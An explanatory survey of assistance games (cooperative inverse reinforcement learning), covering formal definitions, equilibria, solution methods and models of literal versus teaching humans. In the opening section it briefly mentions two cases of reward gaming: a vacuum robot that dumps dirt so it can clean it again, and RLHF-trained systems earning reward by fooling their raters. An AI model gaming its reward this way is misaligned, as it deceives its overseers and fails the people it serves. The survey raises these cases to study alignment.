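# Assistance games and human-AI co-learning: fixed, learning and adapting humans in models of alignment

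## The basic game: one player knows the goal, the other must infer it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards the same goal, which only the person knows. Both players receive the same reward, a number that measures progress towards that goal, so the machine does well only by finding out what the person wants and helping with it. Researchers use the model to study alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and the abbreviation CIRL is still common. The machine is called the assistant or, in many papers, the robot.

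Engineers usually direct an AI system by writing down an objective for it to optimise, but the written objective is often not quite the one they meant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum-cleaning robot is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, so its best plan is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. In an assistance game, the machine instead starts out uncertain about the person's objective and treats what the person does as evidence about it.

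To infer a person's goal from their actions, the assistant needs a model of how goals lead to actions. Someone who knocks a block off a wall, for example, may want a lower wall or may have slipped. Many of the theoretical and experimental results in this area depend on which model the researchers chose.

Companies mostly train their chatbots by another method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, engineers fit a reward function to the ratings, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, object that a system trained this way can earn reward by fooling its raters, whereas the reward in an assistance game depends on what the person wants, not on what they approve of. Lawrence Chan, who worked on assistance games as a student, is less hopeful about them. In *Post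 mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan writes that they never gained much traction because they were too hard to apply to large models and not very fruitful as theory. Laidlaw and colleagues had already weakened the first complaint by training a useful assistant in a far larger game than earlier work had tried. The second is harder to settle because it depends on whether the theory's conclusions still hold under different assumptions about the human.

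### A house that only one player has seen

Laidlaw and colleagues set their game in Minecraft, the block-building game. A person has the plan of a house. The assistant moves around the same 11 by 10 by 10 block grid but has never seen the plan, which could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ structures. Either player can place or break blocks. The pair gains a point for each change that brings the building closer to the plan and loses a point for each wrong one.

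Some kinds of help require very little knowledge of the plan, such as digging out a foundation the person has already outlined, but decorating requires more. In one case the assistant built the walls too tall, the person broke a single block, and the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks. It could infer the height from one broken block only because it had learned what people tend to do when a wall is wrong.

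If the assistant had the plan and worked alone, its task would be a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy maps what a player knows to an action, or to a probability for each action. The optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

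If the assistant isn't given the plan, the task becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state. The agent receives observations that bear on the hidden part, keeps a belief (a probability for each thing the hidden part might be) and acts on that belief. In the Minecraft game, the plan is the hidden part and the person's moves are the observations. Standard methods solve an MDP in polynomial time, but POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so in practice only small ones can be solved exactly. Most experiments with assistance games before *AssistanceZero* had about ten possible goals or fewer.

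### The formal definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game as a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴬ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the superscripts H and A stand for the human and the assistant.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the Minecraft game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world | the blocks in the grid, where the players stand, what they carry |
| Aᴴ, Aᴬ | the human's actions and the assistant's actions | move, place a block, break a block, do nothing |
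| T | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | how the grid changes when both players act |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | every house the person might want |
| R | the shared reward for a step, which depends on the state, both actions and θ | plus one for a correct change, minus one for a wrong one |
| P₀ | the prior: how likely each starting state and each θ is | the collection of houses that supplies the plans |
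| γ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much less a block counts for coming later |

Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a value of θ from P₀. The human sees θ and the assistant does not, although both know P₀. At every step both players see the current state and choose an action, both see what the other did, both receive R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), and the world moves on according to T. The human's policy πᴴ can use θ and the whole history of play. The assistant's policy πᴬ can use only the history. Both players want to maximise the same quantity:

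J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

Here E is the expectation over the draw of θ and any randomness in the world or the policies. The definition doesn't require the human to teach or the assistant to watch closely. If a solution includes such behaviour, that is because it raises J.

The order of moves varies between papers. In the original definition, the players act at the same time, so the assistant can respond to a human action only at the next step. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), the human moves first and the assistant responds within the same step, so the human's action can convey information to the assistant before it acts.

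### Two good conventions, and the cost of mixing them

Because the players share J, they have no conflict of interest. They can still do badly. Suppose a house needs a roof of stone or of wood, each equally likely, and only the human knows which. The human lays the first corner block, on the left or on the right. Every version of the house has both corners, so the choice costs nothing. The assistant sees the block and builds the roof. The right roof is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. These are the expected rewards, the same for both players, for three policies on each side:

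| | Assistant: stone after left, wood after right | Assistant: wood after left, stone after right | Assistant: always stone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: left for stone, right for wood | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Human: left for wood, right for stone | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Human: always left | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected reward given the other player's policy. If the human lays the left block for stone, the assistant's best response is to build stone after left. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. An optimal joint policy is a pair with the highest expected reward. The table has two optimal joint policies, both worth 10, that assign opposite meanings to the same block.

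If the human follows one convention and the assistant follows the other, both get 0, which is worse than the 5 they would get if the assistant ignored the block. This happens even though each policy is optimal when paired with its match. An equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result either. When the human always starts on the left and the assistant always builds stone, neither can improve on 5 by changing alone, so this pair is also a Nash equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves that assistance games in general can have such inferior equilibria, and points out that the same human behaviour can have opposite meanings in different optimal pairs.

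The 2016 paper explicitly leaves this open. Its optimal joint policy is the best the players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human sees θ, but a designer can program only the assistant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) starts from this difficulty. Its players have no common language and must develop one by watching each other's actions over many rounds.

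One solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a policy first and the other best-responds to it. If the human announces "left for stone" and sticks to it, the assistant's best response gives both players a payoff of 10, and the result is the same if the assistant commits first. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that when players share all their interests, the optimal equilibrium is also the Stackelberg equilibrium for each of them. This stops being true once the players' payoffs differ.

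Regret is the gap between the reward the players earned and the reward of some benchmark. In the roof game, the silent pair has a regret of 5 and the pair with crossed conventions has a regret of 10. The benchmark should always be stated, because papers use different ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the assistant with one that knows the true θ, while Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the two players with the best joint policy in hindsight. With two roofs, the two benchmarks are equal. With a third, equally likely material, they differ, because two corners cannot signal three roofs. An assistant that knew θ would still earn 10, but the best joint policy would get the roof right only two times in three and average about 6.7.

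### Reading a goal off an action

In the roof game, the meaning of a block depends on convention. Most human behaviour carries information without any agreement, because people tend to do what gets them what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses this tendency to infer a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. This reverses planning, which starts from a reward function and produces behaviour.

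IRL alone has two faults as a way to build a helpful machine. The first is that the robot adopts the reward it infers as its own, so after watching its owner fetch coffee every morning, it will get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell told the podcast AXRP that the machine should instead watch the routine once and, the next day, make the coffee while the person is washing their face. Assistance games correct the first fault by making the human's reward the assistant's objective. The second, more fundamental fault is that IRL assumes people act as if nobody were watching, when people who know that a machine is learning from them may well act differently.

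To infer anything at all, the assistant needs a human model, the policy that it or its designer assumes the human follows. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))

Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is θ, meaning the immediate reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards. The sum runs over every available action a′. β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random. As β grows, their choices converge on the best action, or split evenly between the best actions if several tie. If they have two options that differ in value by one point, they pick the better one about 73% of the time when β = 1 and about 95% of the time when β = 3.

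Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the formula far beyond demonstrations. For example, when someone switches a robot off, the robot can treat the act as a comparison between being off and carrying on. But the robot must guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess spoils the inference. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the least committal (maximum-entropy) distribution for a person whose choices come, on average, within a set distance of the best. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification, in which working out the best option takes energy. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the formula remains the standard model of human choice in RLHF, even though people systematically depart from it.

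Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a small example of this inference. Two blocks are stacked, and the human and the assistant will add one each. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. The assistant gives the wide shape a probability of 1/3. The human places a block at the side.

Score a correct block at plus one and a wrong block at minus one, and count only the block just placed. If the goal is the wide shape, the side is right and the top is wrong, so a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 picks the side with probability 0.88. If the goal is the L, both places are right and the probability is 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observed action and rescales:

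P(wide | side) = (0.88 × 1/3) / (0.88 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 2/3) ≈ 0.47

The assistant's probability for the wide shape has risen from 33% to 47%. A more reliable human would hardly raise it further. As β grows without limit, the chance that a person who wants the wide shape puts the block at the side rises from 0.88 to 1, but the chance that a person who wants the L does so stays at 0.5, so the assistant's probability rises only to 1/2. This happens because the model assumes that a person who wants the L chooses between side and top without considering what the assistant will infer. If that person instead thought ahead and put the block on top to avoid confusion, a block at the side would, in the same limit, prove that the goal is the wide shape.

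### Three ways to model the human

A fixed human follows a policy that does not change in response to the assistant's policy. Examples include the expert demonstrator in classical IRL and the Boltzmann-rational block-builder with β = 1. A fixed human can still react to the assistant's actions, as the human in the Minecraft experiments reacts to whatever the assistant has built. Laidlaw and colleagues trained that human model by imitation learning, held it constant, and searched for the assistant's best response to it.

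An optimising human picks the best policy given how the assistant will respond. The original theory of optimal joint policies assumes this kind of human. The assumption is the most favourable one for the assistant, and perhaps the least realistic.

A learning human changes with experience. They can learn what they themselves want. Chan gives the example of durian, a fruit that people find hard to judge before they have tasted it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), the subject of Chan's retrospective, studies an assistant for someone who is still learning their own preferences. The human can also learn about the assistant, such as which instructions it misreads. If the assistant updates its policy too, the setting is called co-learning.

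The distinction between fixed and learning humans is not sharp. A person who updates their tastes by an unchanging rule has, mathematically, a fixed policy that takes their past experience as an input. But the assistant has more hidden state to track, because it must infer what the person believes about their own wants as well as what those wants are.

### What the basic game takes for granted

The basic game has one human, who sees the whole state of the world. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that CIRL was meant as the simplest base case, and that the real situation has many people, changing rewards and much partial information. Even with one well-informed human, the game's results depend heavily on four assumptions.

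1. The human knows θ. Chan now finds it "very weird" that the model gives people this knowledge of their own reward function.

2. θ does not change. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues relax this and let θ differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be settled before play begins. The assistant can therefore do nothing to influence what the human will want.

3. The players share a prior. Since both know P₀, the human can work out what the assistant believes after every move and choose the next action accordingly. In the Minecraft game the person would need to know which houses the assistant considers likely, and few users of any real system know anything of the kind.

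4. The human model is correct. Malik and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update for Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that CIRL solutions are optimal only if the human is, and call this a strong assumption. A fixed human model avoids the demand for optimality but still has to match the person. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant which misunderstands how people communicate could perform poorly with real ones, however well it does against its model.

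## The human as part of the environment or as a second player

To compute a policy for the assistant, a designer first has to decide how to model the human. One approach takes the human's policy as a given part of the environment, and the assistant plans around it. The other treats the human as a second player who is also choosing a policy, so a solution has to specify what both of them do. The states, actions and rewards can be the same in both cases.

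### Hidden-goal MDPs

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) model the human as part of the environment in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Laidlaw and colleagues trace assistance games back to this work as well as to CIRL. The model is the hidden-goal MDP, a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. S, T and R have the same roles as in an assistance game, and a finite set of goals, G, replaces Θ. A and A′ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and I_S and I_G together serve as the prior.

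The remaining item, π, is the human's policy, which gives the probability of each human action in each state under each goal. A goal might be a dish a cook wants to make or a folder where a computer user wants to save a file. π is part of the problem definition, as T is, and Fern and colleagues write that it "need not be optimal in any sense". The human and the assistant take turns, and the assistant sees everything except the goal.

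Because the human's policy π is given, the assistant can treat its move and the human's reply as a single random step of the world. If it knew the goal, it would face an ordinary MDP. There is one such MDP for each possible goal, and the assistant can't tell which it is in, so the problem is a POMDP.

The same reduction works when both players act at once. Hadfield-Menell calls the result an assistance POMDP. For a human who follows a known policy πᴴ, the chance of seeing action aᴴ and arriving in state s′ is

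P(s′, aᴴ | s, θ, aᴬ) = T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ)

and after seeing aᴴ the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, as in the block-stacking example. A POMDP solver needs nothing else about the human. If the human also reacts to earlier events, the designer can add a record of those events to the state. The policy that solves this POMDP is, by construction, the assistant's best response to πᴴ. Rohin Shah and colleagues set out the reduction in general form in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and the Minecraft assistant, with its constant human model, is a very large case of it.

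In the worst case, a hidden-goal MDP is no easier to solve than an ordinary POMDP over a short horizon, even though it has only one hidden fact, which never changes. Removing all randomness from the world reduces the short-horizon POMDP from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete, a class that researchers believe to be easier. Fern and colleagues prove that a hidden-goal MDP stays PSPACE-complete even without that randomness, because the human's actions can be random instead. However, their proof uses an unusual human who chooses actions by coin toss and reveals almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

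A very simple assistant does well when the human is more reasonable. Fern and colleagues define a restricted game in which the human is competent alone, always accepts useful help and loses nothing when the help is useless. Each accepted offer earns one point. The assistant offers whatever is most likely to be useful now, without planning ahead. Fern and colleagues prove that its expected regret, compared with an assistant that knows the goal, is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures the initial uncertainty about the goal.

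The reason is easiest to see if the goal fully determines what the human does. The assistant always predicts the most probable next move, so when it is wrong, the human's move had a probability of at most one half. Seeing that move therefore at least doubles the probability of the true goal. With 1,024 equally likely goals, that probability starts at 1/1,024 and can double only ten times before reaching 1, so the assistant makes at most ten mistakes.

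The designer of a real assistant seldom knows π. Fern and colleagues' assistant starts with a prior that favours near-optimal policies and updates it while observing the person. They tested this approach with people playing two simple computer games and finding folders on a desktop computer, and report that it substantially reduced users' effort in all three tasks. Treating the human as part of the environment can therefore produce useful assistants for real people, at least when the goals are few and ordinary behaviour reveals them.

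### Paperclips and staples

A human modeled as part of the environment has no reason to teach the assistant. The human's policy π could describe someone who teaches, since Fern and colleagues allow any policy, but the model would not explain why that person teaches. π would also stay the same if the designer changed how the assistant learns, whereas a real teacher would adjust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a player for this reason, and they use a small example to show what changes.

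In an apprenticeship game, the human acts during a learning phase and the assistant acts alone afterwards. For example, suppose a human and an assistant make paperclips, each worth θ, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. Only the human knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends.

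The assistant's decision is easier than the human's because rewards are linear in θ, so only the average of its belief, m, matters. Its expected reward is 90(1 − m) from making only staples, 50 from making some of each, and 90m from making only paperclips. It should therefore make only staples if m is below 4/9, only paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each if m is in between.

Now suppose the human is greedy and maximises the value of their own two items, ignoring the fact that the assistant is watching. They make two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. An assistant that knows this policy and sees two staples concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. The assistant is using IRL, which is the best response to a greedy human.

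The human, however, can work out what the assistant will do. Their two items are really a choice between three totals:

| Human makes | Assistant's average θ | Assistant makes | Total reward | Total if θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| one of each | 0.5 | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| two paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, staples are slightly more valuable than paperclips. The greedy choice of two staples earns 1.02 in the first phase, against 1 for one of each. But it leads the assistant to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would be worth 50. The human therefore gains 4.1 later by making one of each at the start, which loses only 0.02.

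The first two totals are equal when 92(1 − θ) = 51, so this trade stops being worthwhile at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.554. A human who takes the assistant's response into account makes one of each for any θ in this range, while a greedy human does so only at a single value of θ.

The assistant has no reason to change its policy in response. If two staples now mean that θ is below 41/92, the average falls to about 0.22 and making 90 staples is still best. One of each still implies an average of 0.5. The two policies are therefore best responses to each other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that they form the optimal pair. IRL is the assistant's best response to a greedy human, but the human's best response to IRL is not the greedy policy. They write this as br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the greedy "expert" policy and br is a best response.

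The gain from teaching is small in this example. Averaged over every θ, the greedy human and the IRL assistant together earn 69 points. The teaching human raises this to about 69.27, which is nearly all of the available gain, since an assistant that knew θ from the start would raise it only to about 69.28. The example proves that people can have a reason to depart from expert behaviour, but not that the departure is usually worth much.

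Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from this that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations meant for fast learning. They note that wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing software bugs, and cite an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses. In the paperclip game, wrongly assuming that the human is greedy happens to be harmless. When the human makes one of each, the assistant will conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, which may well be wrong, but it will still make the right supplies.

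### Demonstrations on a grid

The potential gain is larger when the human has more to convey. In the main experiment of the 2016 paper, a simulated human moves across a grid for the first half of the game while the assistant watches. The assistant then starts from a random square and acts alone. The reward of a square depends on how close it is to several fixed points, whose locations both players know. θ gives each point a weight between −1 and 1.

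An expert demonstrator heads for the square with the highest reward and stays there. From this the assistant learns where the best square is and little else. An instructive demonstrator chooses the route τ that maximises

φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

where φ(τ) adds up how much time the route spends near each point. The first term is the reward the human collects. In the second, φ_θ is the total the assistant would expect to see from someone with goal θ, and η sets how much reward the human will give up to match it. In the example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate, the map has two areas of high reward, and the instructive demonstrator visits both.

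They compared the two demonstrators on 500 random values of θ, with 3 points on the map and again with 10. The assistant used a standard IRL algorithm throughout. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages in his thesis. Lower is better in both right-hand columns.

| Points on the map | Demonstrator | Regret | Error in the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
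| 10 | expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With three points, instructive demonstrations removed almost all of the regret. With ten points, the assistant's regret fell by almost three quarters even though its estimate of the rewards barely improved. Presumably the assistant learned what it needed from the demonstrations to decide where to go, and much of the remaining error concerned squares it had no reason to visit.

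The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of teaching. Regret here covers only the phase in which the assistant acts alone, so it leaves out any reward the demonstrator gave up while demonstrating. Both demonstrators were also programs, and the instructive one was designed around the assistant's learning algorithm, which a person would have to guess.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also varied how close to optimal the assistant expected its teacher to be. Regret was lowest for an intermediate expectation. An assistant that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees. If it expects optimal behaviour, the human can't show it which goal is the real one, because many different goals have the same optimal route.

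### Solving for both policies at once

The paperclip game is small enough to solve by trying everything. In general, two players with the same reward but different information face a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Solving these is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time. They are hard because each player keeps seeing things that the other doesn't, so each has to track what the other might believe, including what the other might believe about them.

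An assistance game has much less of this. Only one fact is private, θ, and the human learns it once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this with a device from control theory, an imaginary coordinator who directs both players:

1. The coordinator sees what both players can see, namely the state and all past actions, but not θ.
2. At each step it gives the assistant an action. It gives the human a decision rule, which lists an action for every possible value of θ.
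3. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
4. The coordinator sees that action and rules out every θ for which the rule listed a different one.

In the roof game, for example, the coordinator can give the human the rule "left for stone, right for wood". When the human lays the left block, the coordinator rules out wood and tells the assistant to build a stone roof.

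The coordinator is a single decision-maker with partial information, so its problem is a POMDP. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), which has |S| · |Θ| possible values. In a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state must also include each player's history of private observations, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

The coordinator uses only public information, so each player can work out the coordinator's instructions without receiving them. The coordinator can also reproduce any pair of policies by issuing the matching actions and rules. Its best policy therefore gives the optimal joint policy for the game.

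The reduction also shows that the players can act optimally without remembering the whole history. Any POMDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current belief. The coordinator and the assistant have the same belief b about θ, because both see the same things and know the rules in force. So some optimal pair has the form πᴬ(s, b) for the assistant and πᴴ(s, b, θ) for the human. In technical terms, b is a sufficient statistic for the history.

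In Fern and colleagues' model, the human's policy depends only on the state and the goal. The second player's policy also depends on b, and teaching depends on this input.

### Planning without listing every rule

The reduction keeps the number of hidden states small but makes the number of actions very large. At each step, the coordinator chooses one of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| decision rules and one of |Aᴬ| actions for the assistant. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a kitchen where the human and the assistant can each prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. With two possible recipes, the coordinator has 4² × 4 = 64 joint choices at every step. With ten, it would have more than four million.

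Most of those rules are pointless, and Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid considering them. A POMDP solver typically works backwards from the end of the game. It builds conditional plans for the assistant, each of which specifies an action now and a further plan for every possible human action. For each plan σ it stores a value V for every state and every θ. A human who knows θ can read the best action straight off those stored values:

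V(σ; s, θ) = max over aᴴ of { R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴬ) · V(σ(aᴴ); s′, θ) }

The sum runs over the next states s′, and σ(aᴴ) is the plan that the assistant follows after seeing aᴴ. The solver now finds the human's best action separately for each θ. With ten recipes, it compares 4 actions ten times instead of searching all 4¹⁰ (about a million) combinations. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

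With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took about 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory on a 16-gigabyte machine, while the new one solved a game with six recipes in about 0.3 seconds. The same idea also speeds up approximate solvers, and Malik and colleagues solved a game with around 10¹⁰ states.

Kitchen problems of this size are still much smaller than the tasks people want help with. According to Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, planning over beliefs remains too slow to run while a robot is working, even after this improvement. They avoid this planning only in a special class of games, where a single action can reveal the goal.

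With the new method, researchers could also see what optimal pairs do in games that nobody had been able to solve. Suppose the recipes are a sandwich (two bread, one meat) and a tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). The assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup makes tomatoes. If the human wants a sandwich, they do nothing, and the assistant infers from this that they don't want soup.

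Pausing for a turn would slow down someone cooking alone, but it doesn't delay the pair in the game, because a sandwich has three ingredients and two cooks can make four in two rounds. An IRL assistant can't interpret the pause correctly, since it assumes that the human cooks as if alone and picks at random among the ingredients the recipe calls for. In experiments with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the pair that played optimally always made the right dish, while the pair with the IRL assistant failed up to half the time.

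### Programming only one of the players

The coordinator is a simplifying assumption, since a designer can program only the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call programming both players "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggest that the reduction might still help train people to be better teachers.

A proof in Hadfield-Menell's thesis shows how badly the assumption can fit a real person. A human demonstrates a route across ground without lava, and the assistant later has to choose on its own between a region with lava and one without. The human either likes or dislikes lava, with equal probability and equal strength. The demonstration ground has two equally good routes, so in an optimal joint policy the human takes one to signal that lava is good and the other to signal that it is bad.

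A coordinator can assign those meanings, but a person who doesn't know the code will pick a route for no particular reason, and an assistant that applies the code will wrongly infer a firm opinion about lava from the choice. A fixed human model that breaks ties at random avoids this mistake, because under that model the route carries no information about lava. But an assistant with that model would also learn nothing about lava from the route chosen by a person who was using the code.

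Malik and colleagues' calculation works even for an imperfect human, as long as the probability of each action depends on how good that action is once the assistant's response is taken into account. For instance, the designer can replace the maximum in the formula with an average over the choices of a Boltzmann-rational human, who makes mistakes but, unlike a fixed human, adapts to the assistant. This human must still know how the assistant would respond to each possible action. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues drop the coordinator and have each player learn its own policy.

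How much this distinction matters depends on whether people act to teach the assistant. Malik and colleagues tested simulated humans in a kitchen with three ingredients and four recipes, averaging the results over assistants trained to expect different levels of rationality. When the human considered how the assistant would respond, the pair made the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if the human was Boltzmann-rational. When the human cooked as if alone, success fell to about 70% for a rational human and about 40% for one who made mistakes.

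Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with real people, which they describe as very preliminary. It gave some encouraging signs that people teach when they work with a robot, and that an assistant trained to expect teaching can use it better than an IRL assistant.

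## Humans who teach and assistants that expect to be taught

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes literal humans, who act as if alone, from pedagogic humans, who act to inform the robot. It uses an example like this one. A household robot watches its owner walk home where a path runs beside a lawn. The robot knows that people may always use the path, but not whether they may cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, both routes suit a literal owner equally well, so they take either with equal probability. A pedagogic owner would always walk on the grass in that case, because using the path would leave the robot in doubt.

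An assistant can interpret the walk in two ways as well. A literal assistant assumes that the human is literal. If it initially thinks the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, seeing its owner on the path raises its probability of "forbidden" to 2/3. A pragmatic assistant assumes that the human is pedagogic, so it treats each action as a deliberate signal. It becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed. That certainty is unjustified if the owner was just walking home.

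The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language. *Reasoning in Reference Games* (Franke and Degen, 2016) gives the example of someone who complains "I hurt my finger". Listeners take this to mean a finger other than the thumb, because the speaker could easily have said "thumb".

Each of these players reasons about a simpler one, so researchers arrange them in levels. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use the following labels:

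| Level | Player | How the player decides |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | literal human | makes Boltzmann-rational choices, valuing each action as if working alone |
| R1 | literal assistant | updates its belief by Bayes' rule as if H0 had acted, then responds |
| H2 | pedagogic human | makes Boltzmann-rational choices, valuing each action by the result once R1 has responded |
| R3 | pragmatic assistant | updates its belief as if H2 had acted, then responds |

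The greedy human in the paperclip game is an H0 and the teaching human is an H2. The levels could continue to H4, R5 and beyond, but most of the debate is about whether a designer should build R1 or R3.

### A model of teaching from cognitive science

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) introduced the pragmatic assistant to the theory of assistance games. It replaced the perfectly rational human of the 2016 theory with one based on psychologists' models of how people teach.

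In those models, a teacher favours examples that make the learner believe the right thing. For instance, someone drawing even numbers at random would be equally likely to produce {2, 2, 2} or {2, 18, 202}. But Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Showing versus Doing* that a learner who saw the first list would probably conclude that the concept was "the number 2". A teacher of "even numbers" therefore picks the second.

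Fisac and colleagues changed the teacher's aim. In their model, the human wants the task to go well and cares about the assistant's beliefs only because a better-informed assistant helps more. The human chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula, and the value of each action includes its effect on the assistant's belief. The assistant then updates its belief using the probabilities from that formula.

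The problem is circular because the value of an action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the values of the actions. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game, looking at each step for a human policy and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. They call the result a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium.

They tested it in a simulated kitchen with four recipes. The table gives the chance that the pair made the right meal when the assistant started with no information about which recipe the human wanted.

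| Human's reliability | Literal human and literal assistant | Pedagogic human and pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Both players change between the two columns, so the table can't show how much of the gain came from better teaching and how much from better interpretation. A smaller example with two recipes isolates the effect of interpretation, because the human acts identically in both versions. The human wants soup, but the assistant initially believes the human wants salad. On the second turn the human waits instead of chopping spinach, and only the pragmatic assistant infers from the pause that the meal isn't salad.

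All of these humans were simulated and followed the model exactly. Fisac and colleagues also warn that a game may have several equilibria, like the two conventions in the roof game, though they note that people tend to settle on the most obvious one.

### When the human isn't teaching

Milli and Dragan ask what happens if the designer has misjudged which kind of human the assistant will meet. Write U(H, R) for the payoff that a human H and an assistant R earn together. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game where both players receive the same payoff,

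U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3)

The proof takes one step for each inequality:

1. R3 is the best response to H2, so no other assistant does better with a pedagogic human.
2. H2 chose its policy to work well with R1, so it does at least as well with R1 as H0 does.
3. R1 is the best response to H0, so no other assistant does better with a literal human.

The proof requires only that a pedagogic human do no worse with a literal assistant than a literal human would, so the pedagogic human doesn't have to teach well. Performance can be measured by the reward or by how accurately the assistant identifies the goal.

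A literal assistant with a pedagogic human therefore never does worse than a pragmatic assistant with a literal human. The literal assistant is also more predictable, since both of its payoffs lie between the pragmatic assistant's best and worst.

However, the theorem doesn't determine which assistant to build, because a designer can't choose the human. R3 does at least as well as R1 with people who teach, and no better than R1 with people who don't. The ranking doesn't show whether it is worse to use R1 with someone who teaches or R3 with someone who doesn't.

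Milli and Dragan took their evidence about people from an experiment by Ho and colleagues. Sixty online participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible sets of rewards. The participants knew which colours were safe. Some simply played for points. The others also learned that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would add to their own bonus.

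People who were showing the task visited a wider range of safe colours than people who were just doing it, and sometimes looped back and forth between them. On average they returned to squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for the others. A standard IRL algorithm also recovered the true rewards better from their moves.

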